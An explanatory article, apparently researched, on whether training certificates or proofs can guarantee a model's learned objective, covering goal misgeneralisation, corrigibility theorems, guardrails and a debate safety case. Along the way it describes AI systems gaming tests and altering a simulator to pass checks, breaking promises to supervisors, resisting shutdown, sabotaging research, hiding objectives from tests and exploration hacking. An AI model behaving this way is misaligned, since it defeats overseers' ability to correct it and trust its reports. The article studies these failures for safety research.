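# What training processes can guarantee about a learned objective

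## What it would mean to guarantee a learned objective

Developers of machine-learning systems choose a measure of performance, either a loss to minimise or a reward to maximise, rather than writing the rules by which a model acts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until the score is good. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action or output based on the history, which is everything that has happened in the interaction so far. A policy can look purposeful, as when a chess program plays to win or a coding assistant works towards code that runs. A trained model's learned objective is the goal its behaviour serves. It may differ from the training score and from the intended objective, which is whatever the developers want the model to pursue, whether or not they have written it down.

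Many arguments that an AI system will be safe rest on its learned objective. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so people hope that a model with the right goal will also act well in untested situations. The strongest support available for that hope is a certificate, a statement about a model that comes with a proof or a stated error probability and holds under listed assumptions. Mathematics and statistics supply several kinds of certificate. It is hard to determine whether any of them concerns the goal, partly because people use "the objective" for at least three different things.

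### Three things called the objective

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, as a way to produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the underlying belief that training yields a model that optimises the function its developers specified. Standard learning theory splits the gap between the trained model's score and the best possible score into a sum of three non-negative errors. Approximation error arises because the model may be too small to express the best solution, estimation error because the training data is only a finite sample of the world, and optimisation error because the search stops before it finds the optimum. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, and in practice none of them is.

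That point alone is modest, since a model could fall slightly short of the optimum and still have the right goal in any sense that matters. Estimation error is more serious because, as Maier and colleagues point out, a finite sample changes the function being optimised, and far more solutions fit the sample than fit the world.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names three kinds of objective that can differ. The base objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. The behavioural objective is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise. A mesa-objective ("mesa" is Greek for below, the counterpart of "meta") is a goal represented inside the model, which the model uses to search through possible outputs and rank them. A model need not have a mesa-objective. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in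 a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. We can still say that the cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap, but that description is useless even though it is true.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the behavioural sense into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model of a cheese-seeker with that level of skill predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for blind guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese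 scores 0.69, but a mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the measure reflects only how well the cheese explains the behaviour.

Not everyone accepts that there is a fact about a system's objective to measure. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They argue that neither behaviour nor internals can settle such questions unless we first decide what counts as a goal, and conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Even if one rejects that conclusion, a certificate about an objective requires a definition of "objective", and the result will depend on which definition is chosen.

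### The CoinRun agents

The clearest demonstration that these senses differ comes from a video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with unlimited computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the far left, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin on the far right. The designers wanted to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen.

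In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game to test what such agents were pursuing. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

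An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so measuring the effect requires a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right, wherever the coin was, got it in 55.50 per cent. They plausibly attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

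The agent might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, since either goal would explain this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. They also looked at the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the reward was for the coin, the agent's behaviour fit a goal of moving right, and the critic's estimates favoured the wall. The critic does not choose the agent's moves, so its estimates are not a mesa-objective, and the paper does not claim to demonstrate one. Still, anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

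This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. After a distribution shift, when a model meets cases that differ from those it trained on, it keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. But the developers had to know which coincidence in the training levels to remove.

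In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside another agent from the same project, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances measured in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing cheese. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of 32,768 activations, the researchers could often send the agent to a square they chose.

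This is good evidence that the network represents something goal-like and that the representation affects its behaviour. It does not establish a mesa-objective, because representing where the cheese is does not amount to a search that ranks plans. The agent also had at least two learned objectives and switched between them, which suggests that speaking of a single learned objective is an idealisation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding a coarse map and multi-step plans from the activations of a language model crossing a grid, but still reports that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

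### A wrong signal, and a right signal wrongly generalised

In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for collecting coins, which was what the developers wanted. A different failure occurs when the reward is wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing, which earns it a high reward but endangers the grid.

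Langosco and colleagues observe that measuring the original reward in the new situation distinguishes the two failures. The grid agent scores highly on its training reward while doing harm, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a starker case of the second failure. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it even though it could observe the negative rewards it was accumulating. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability and little evidence about its goals. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the reward to the developers' intentions outer alignment, and matching a model's internal goal to the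 reward inner alignment. Progress on one does not carry over to the other, since a flawless reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent, and the grid agent would have behaved worse if it had generalised flawlessly.

A model that serves its developers' wishes and a model that seeks the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, behave the same way while the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested which goal OpenAI's o3 had, using copies saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The researchers trained pairs of copies on invented documents, one set describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and the other a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a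 supervisor. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when trained on the documents about finishing the task, and 9 per cent when trained on those about honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

A model that optimises for the grader's approval has learned from a wrong signal if the grader is flawed, but has generalised incorrectly from a correct signal if the grader was right throughout training. The training scores would look the same in both cases.

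### Average and uniform error

CoinRun also shows how a good score can coexist with a bad goal. This is possible partly because an average can hide large errors on rare histories. Suppose a learned utility function, which assigns a value to every history, is exact except on one history in a million, where it is wrong by 1. Its mean squared error is only one in a million, but its uniform error, the largest error over all histories however rare, is 1.

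Average error depends on how often each case comes up. If the model is later used where the bad history comes up half the time, the mean squared error rises from one in a million to one half, though the function has not changed. The uniform error stays at 1 in both settings, but it is much harder to establish by testing, because a million random draws would still miss the bad history about 37 per cent of the time.

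*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Call a training level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there earns less than the maximum reward under the right goal, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels. Scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, it will accept this one whenever α is no larger than ε. In CoinRun α was zero, so even perfect optimisation could have produced the wrong-goal policy. The theorem establishes only that training can produce such a policy, and whether it does depends on which solutions the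 training algorithm tends to find.

Their alternative is to train on the worst case, with an adversary picking the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is how much worse a policy does on the true objective than the best available policy. In their basic setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has no regret in any level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has regret of at most ε in every level and in any mixture of levels it might meet in deployment.

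A uniform guarantee rules out goal misgeneralisation within the given set of levels. It requires that developers can train on the levels that would reveal a wrong goal and have a reward they can trust there. Existing methods only approximate this guarantee. In the experiments, they resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, but not always.

### What a certificate contains

Suppose developers test the original CoinRun agent on 299 fresh levels from the training generator, and it takes the coin in every one. They can then say, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such levels, because an agent that failed in 1 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299. This certificate is sound, and five questions help clarify what it guarantees.

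1. What is it about? Collecting coins, which is behaviour.
2. Which inputs does it cover? Levels from that generator, all with the coin at the right-hand end.
3. How certain is it? 95 per cent, for an average failure rate.
4. What does it assume? That the levels are independent draws, that the test records successes correctly, and that the agent does not change afterwards.
5. What access does it need? Only the ability to run the agent.

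An agent that runs right and has no interest in coins earns exactly the same certificate.

More ambitious certificates have the same parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with a quantitative guarantee built from a specification of what is safe, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks one against the other. The world model determines which situations the guarantee covers, so it should include every future effect relevant to the specification. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability or an asymptotic result, which holds only in a limit, such as infinite data.

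A proof removes the 5 per cent but still depends on assumptions. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an accepted proof of safety guarantees a safe system only if, among other conditions, the verifier accepts only valid proofs and the mathematical definition of safety captures what people mean by the word. The verifier is itself a program, so its soundness also needs support. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes a similar point about its own proposal, in which an agent's action would carry a short, checkable proof that it satisfied a formal rule. The proof covers only the rule as written, and human governance must determine whether that rule reflects safety or ethics.

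Access to the model is easy to overlook, but it may matter most for guarantees about objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a scale that runs from observing a model's outputs, through documentation and partial access to its internals, to full access and beyond. They judge behavioural evidence sufficient to bound bias or robustness and to show that a capability is present, but not to show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals one during tests produces the same results as a model that never had it. They do not think the study of model internals is mature enough to show this on its own.

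Proofs of alignment tend to start from premises about the model's objective, such as that it has one, that this objective is close to the intended one, and that it persists. A certificate can support such a premise only if it is about the objective, in some definite sense of the word. It therefore matters which certificates concern the objective and which concern only behaviour.

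## What alignment proofs assume about the objective

Several published arguments are meant to prove that an AI system will be safe, or safe with high probability, but they assume different things about its learned objective. One assumes the objective is exactly right. Another allows errors in the objective if they are small on every history. Others assume nothing about the objective and rely instead on a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions, or on a setting where no single mistake matters much.

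### An exact objective

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and others proposed five conditions for corrigibility. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off-switch, not try to get itself switched off, create only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that an agent that simply maximises a reward does not, in general, meet these conditions. Such an agent earns nothing after it shuts down, so it resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero. If some action would replace all its future rewards with a constant larger than anything it could otherwise earn, it takes that action. To fix this, Nayebi builds deference into the objective.

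Theorem 1 concerns a game with one round. An assistant observes part of the state of the world, may send the human a message, and then makes one of three moves. It can act at once, which disables the off-switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human, who either approves it or switches the assistant off. Or it can switch itself off. Its objective is a weighted sum of five utility functions:

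1. Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves.
2. Switch access is 0 if the move leaves the off-switch as likely to work as before, and can fall to −1 if it does not.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything in the message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, that is, for changing how well the world serves a range of other goals.
5. Task usefulness lies between −B and B.

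The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list, and the theorem requires large enough gaps between them:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the size of the smallest caution penalty above zero

To see why the optimal policy defers, suppose that B is 1, the caution penalty is always either 0 or 1, and the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An assistant that waits gets 10 for deference. Even if it then lies (−4), causes the greatest possible side effects (−3) and does the task as badly as possible (−1), it ends up with 2. An assistant that acts at once gets −10 for deference, and even with a truthful message (+4) and a perfect result (+1) it ends up with −5. So waiting is better by at least 7, whatever the state of the world and whatever the human does. A policy that sometimes acts at once would therefore score higher if it always waited instead, so it can't be optimal.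 Similar comparisons show that an optimal assistant never lies and never causes avoidable side effects, with margins of 3 and 1.

The theorem shows that the five goals can be weighted so that no gain in usefulness outweighs a loss of deference, truthfulness or caution. But the assistant defers because the term with the most weight in its objective rewards deference, and the theorem does not cover how a model would come to have that objective.

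Deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi gives an example in which the action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, and follows instructions, but the outcome is worth −2 every time. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume in addition that the human always switches the assistant off when stopping looks better than going ahead, and that stopping does no harm on average.

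### The five assumptions

Theorem 1 rests on five assumptions about the objective. Other proofs keep, weaken or replace them.

1. The model has an objective. Its behaviour is that of something maximising a utility function over histories. This need not be true of a trained network, and it fits the maze agent, with its two competing goals, badly.
2. The objective is close to the intended one on every history. In Theorem 1 they are identical. In CoinRun they came apart as soon as the coin moved.
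3. Behaviour follows from the objective. Theorem 1 concerns optimal policies, but a model could represent the right goal and plan badly, or act on something else.
4. The objective persists. A single round gives it no time to change, but a deployed model may face retraining, tampering or a chance to modify itself.
5. The intended objective is correctly specified. The five utilities have to capture what people want from a corrigible assistant.

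### Small error on every history

No developer could write these utilities down exactly for a language model. Nayebi suggests stand-ins, such as the probability that the model assigns to stopping for deference, and fact-checking against retrieved documents for truthfulness. Any stand-in will be wrong sometimes, so Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. The model error m is the largest gap, on any history, between the learned utility and the true one. The planning error p is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best available. Count it as a failure if the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes side effects. Then

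P(failure) ≤ C(p + 4m),

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. With the weights above, C is 1/7 + 1/3 + 1, or about 1.48.

The paper's abstract states that the result holds when each utility is "learned to mean-squared error ε". The theorems require much more, because m is a maximum over all histories. The utility function in the earlier example is exact except on one history in a million, where it is wrong by 1. With perfect planning, if the bound used its mean squared error, the assistant would fail at most six times in a million. But the bound uses the uniform error, which is 1, so it puts the probability of failure at no more than 590 per cent, which is vacuous.

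In principle, a developer could get a small uniform error by driving the average error down far enough, provided every history has some minimum frequency. To bring the failure bound down to 5 per cent, the uniform error m has to be at most 0.0085. An error of that size on a one-in-a-million history adds only about seven parts in a hundred billion to the mean squared error, so the developer would have to get the mean below that figure to rule the error out. Most histories in a long conversation are far rarer than one in a million, so the mean would have to be lower still.

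The planning error, p, contains a further assumption. Nayebi measures it by the true utility, so it already includes any loss from learning the wrong one. Every failure lowers true utility by at least the relevant margin, so a policy within p of the best fails with probability at most Cp, whatever m is. This premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because developers cannot optimise a policy against a utility function they do not have. Training might instead produce a policy within q of the best by the learned utility. The learned utility is wrong by at most m for each of the trained policy and the truly best policy, so the trained policy is within q + 2m of the best by the true utility. Its failure probability is then at most C(q + 2m), which again depends on the uniform error m. An average error would suffice here only if it were taken over the histories that the trained policy and its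 safer alternatives produce, and these may look nothing like the training data.

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, in which the assistant can also launch sub-agents. It uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward in the next round counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. The bound becomes

P(failure) ≤ C′ (p + 4m/(1 − γ)) (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where C′ is like C except that each margin is smaller, by the most that a safe move now could cost in later rounds. The long factor at the end is there because an agent that discounts the future loses little by misbehaving late, so even a small planning error leaves room for late failures.

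The bound holds only if each margin exceeds that possible later loss. Nayebi states that, in the most favourable case, developers can arrange this through the weights alone if γ is below one third. That figure comes from raising one weight at a time, and the real limit is lower. The caution margin is always less than α₄. The possible later loss is 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes α₁, α₂, α₃ and α₄. That sum is more than 4α₄, so the margin can exceed the loss only if 8γ is less than 1 − γ, which requires γ to be below one ninth. An agent with γ that low gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next round, and the long factor in its failure bound passes 400 million by the tenth round.

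For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, which limits the value of later rounds. Even if that works, the bound still requires a very small uniform error. With γ at 0.99 and 100 rounds, it multiplies that error by about 69,000, and then by C′.

Theorem 3 includes two other guarantees, both of little practical use. The first concerns how much control people have lost, measured from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the chance that this measure passes a level λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Since λ cannot exceed 1, the bound over ten rounds is never below 95 per cent. The second guarantee is that people benefit overall. It requires task usefulness to equal its maximum, B, in every safe round, and even then the formula permits no error.

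Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is the ordinary machine-learning task of covering enough data and generalising from it. But ordinary generalisation bounds limit the average error, while Theorems 2 and 3 require a limit on the maximum error. The theorems are useful mainly because they show how demanding that requirement is.

### An objective that persists

Theorem 3 assumes that any sub-agent the assistant launches inherits all five utilities unchanged. Nayebi proposes hard-wiring the utilities and proves that if an adversary can overwrite them, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave.

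Research on tiling agents concerns when an agent would choose to preserve its own objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the term for agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe, which requires proving that anything the system proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a formal system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then every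 generation would be weaker than the last.

Some approaches partly avoid the obstacle, but each has conditions. Earlier work showed that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on this by showing that causal graphs with a specific structure meet this condition. *Working through a small tiling result* describes a program that proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly, and acknowledges that the method is brittle.

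*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates a result by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that choose a whole policy in advance by its expected value. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has coherent beliefs and is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real agent is logically omniscient. The paper replaces that condition with weaker ones, under which the incentive to self-modify shrinks to zero on average over time. The incentive can still occasionally be strong, and one such occasion is enough for an agent to change its objective permanently.

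Even a perfect tiling theorem would leave much of the persistence assumption unsupported. Tiling concerns changes that an agent chooses, but developers retrain a model without its approval, and retraining may shift its objective. These theorems also assume an agent that already has a definite objective and reasons about its successors. Tiling would preserve that objective even if it were wrong.

### A true theory in the prior

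One can check an agent's actions before it takes them instead of making assumptions about its objective. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The design follows the guaranteed safe AI pattern of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the proofs, the agent proposing the actions can have any objective or none.

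The guardrail uses a collection of theories about the world, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. It gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights as data comes in. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if that person is in the minority. Acting on the most alarming forecast is safe, but a single far-fetched theory can then block every action. So the guardrail uses the most alarming forecast among the theories that remain plausible.

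The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior weight w. While it generates the data, the reciprocal of its current weight never rises in expectation, so the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δw. If α is less than δw, the true theory is then always among the plausible ones, except with probability δ. When it is among them, the highest harm estimate from the plausible theories is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

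This guarantee holds at every moment and in every context, including after a distribution shift. But it requires w to be above zero, so the initial set of theories has to include the exact truth about how the data arises. It also requires a threshold α that depends on w, which nobody knows. If the true theory began with a weight of one in a million, a 95 per cent guarantee would need α below one in 20 million. A threshold that low admits very many theories, and the guardrail blocks an action if any of them predicts too much harm.

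Bengio and colleagues observed this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a "bandit" exploded if the reward in any step passed a threshold. There were 1,024 theories about the rewards, all with equal prior weight, and one of them was true by construction. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore required α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had an even chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' forecasts, which comes with no such guarantee.

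If none of the theories is true and the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. This measure is a kind of average error that weights each discrepancy by how often the observation occurs, so the closest theory can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to use theories that explain only part of the data, which might remove the need for one complete and correct theory.

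Specifying harm is a harder problem. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred. Under another, it means that the system has recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the data leave their relative prior weights unchanged. The original CoinRun levels likewise could not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall. If the recording fails, the data will favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. With a small enough α, the guardrail takes both theories into account for as long as the recording has worked. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering.

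Finally, the theorems assume that the guardrail calculates the weights correctly. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate them, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors. A low average error would not be enough against an agent that searches for the cases where the error is large. The approach removes the assumption that the agent's objective is accurate on every history, but a practical version may need a similar assumption about the guardrail.

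### Low average error

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on an AI agent making few mistakes on average, rather than on its having the right objective. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

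The developers train the agent through debate. One copy of the model breaks an answer into smaller claims, another assigns probabilities to those claims, and a simulated human judge decides the parts that remain in dispute. The aim is a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, which here means giving correct answers. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, in which neither could gain much by changing its policy.
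2. Near any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly larger figure, ε, during deployment, because training continues.
4. In this setting, an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

None of these claims is about a goal inside the model. A model might seek only the judge's approval, as late copies of o3 seemed to seek their grader's, but this poses no special problem as long as the judge rewards correct answers and training continues. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it, so the fourth claim allows even for a model with the worst possible objective.

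The argument still needs a good deal of support. Evidence for the second claim would come from comparing debate with an enormous computation that follows every argument and counterargument to its end. That computation must give true answers, which requires human judgements free of serious systematic error. Its answers must also stay the same when the probabilities inside it change slightly. So the argument still assumes that the intended objective is correctly specified, but in the form of an assumption about human judges.

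The first claim has a larger gap. A model might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. This behavior, called exploration hacking, would leave the model far from the equilibrium even though its training appeared to have finished. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up much higher rewards, but they say nobody knows how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward holds up, that is some evidence that it was not holding back better strategies. They consider this problem more tractable than ruling out a bad goal, because developers can define reward precisely and have no comparable definition of scheming.

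The fourth claim depends on a low-stakes condition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most any single decision can change total utility, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. In such a setting, continued training with a perfect objective could keep total regret, compared with an aligned system, to the order of ρk√T.

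This bound is attractive because regret grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Suppose that ρ is 1 and k is 10, and ignore constant factors. Over a million decisions the regret is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Over 100 million it is 100,000, or 0.001 per decision. The system keeps making mistakes when conditions change, but each mistake does little harm and retraining corrects it. However, the standard proofs of such bounds require a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have, so for them the bound is a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem.

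Debate training would not supply a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for its error rate, ε′, which makes the regret of order ρk√T + ρε′T. If ρ is 1 and ε′ is 1 per cent, the new term is 10,000 over a million decisions and a million over 100 million. The average regret per decision from adapting to new conditions shrinks over time, but the regret from a flawed training signal stays at 0.01 per decision.

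To show that this much error is tolerable, the developers have to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 100, and that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, of which 1 per cent are bad on average. If the errors were independent, a run would almost never contain 100 of them. But an adversary would concentrate its errors in some runs. The average guarantees only that no more than one run in ten contains 100 or more bad actions, since a larger share would push the average above 1 per cent. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but doesn't stop errors from clustering within one.

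### When one mistake is enough

The debate argument fails in high-stakes settings, where one or a few decisions can do irreparable damage. Its fourth claim is false there by definition, and its third fails because retraining corrects a mistake only after the model has made it. A model could also behave well until the one decision that matters, then disable the process that would have corrected it. The regret bound remains true, but if ρ is as large as everything at stake, so is ρk√T, and the bound is vacuous.

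Much of learning theory shares this weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with guarantees on regret essentially try every possible behaviour, on the assumption that any mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues instead treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of getting through a whole run is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in every round has a high average payoff but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 rounds. The learner can ask a mentor for help, but in general any algorithm either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

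Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their approach to such settings by using debate to evaluate candidate actions before the agent carries any out. They think this might repair the third claim, but it would only partly repair the fourth. They do not consider the whole argument strong with current techniques, even where the stakes are low.

### Which proof needs which assumption

Every safety argument that drops an assumption about the agent's objective adds one about something else, such as the guardrail's theories or how much harm a mistake would do. All of the safety arguments also require a correct specification of what people want. The tiling theorems don't require one, but only because they apply to preserving any objective, good or bad.

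| Assumption | Nayebi, Theorem 1 | Nayebi, Theorems 2 and 3 | Bengio and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues | Tiling theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has an objective | Yes | Yes, at least in its behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| It is close to the intended one on every history | Yes, exactly | Yes, within a small uniform error | No, but the true theory must be in the prior | No, but errors must be rare and cheap | No |
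| Behaviour follows from it | Yes, optimally | Yes, almost optimally | No, but the guardrail must calculate correctly | No, but training must find near-best play in debate | Yes |
| It persists | Trivially, in one round | Yes, including in sub-agents | No | No, but training must continue | This is what they try to prove |
| The intended objective is correctly specified | Yes | Yes | Yes, for harm | Yes, through the human judges | No |

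## Generalisation bounds on average loss

The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues needs an agent that rarely errs on average, whereas Nayebi's theorems need a small error on every history. Statistical learning theory offers many guarantees about average error, called generalisation bounds. They limit how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases already checked.

### A test on held-out data

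The simplest certificate needs only a test set that played no part in training. Suppose a model answers 10,000 held-out questions and gets 8 per cent of them wrong. Its true error rate, over all questions from the same source, may be higher, because the model may have been lucky in the test. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on such luck. If n independent quantities all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

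true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. With 10,000 questions, the penalty is 1.2 percentage points, so the developers can state that the true error rate is at most 9.2 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the penalty would be 3.9 points. Halving the penalty takes four times as much data.

The inequality holds for models of any size and any kind of question, as long as the questions are drawn independently from one source. This generality makes it loose. For the CoinRun agent that took the coin in all 299 test levels, it gives an upper bound of 7.1 per cent on the failure rate, compared with 1 per cent from the direct calculation for a perfect record.

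Developers must also choose the model before they see the test results, and this condition is easy to break. If 1,024 programs answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right. Picking that program because of its perfect score gives no evidence that it will do better than chance on new questions. Training also picks from candidates by their scores, but from a vastly larger set, so developers cannot simply put a score on the training data into Hoeffding's formula.

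### Paying for the search

Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning deals with this problem. A learner has a set of candidate models, a loss, and a finite sample of independent examples. With high probability ("probably"), it must return a model whose expected loss is close to the best in the set ("approximately correct"). One way to prove that it does is to make Hoeffding's inequality hold for all the candidates at once. With K candidates, we allow the inequality to fail with probability at most δ/K for each, so the probability that it fails for at least one is at most δ. The penalty becomes √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

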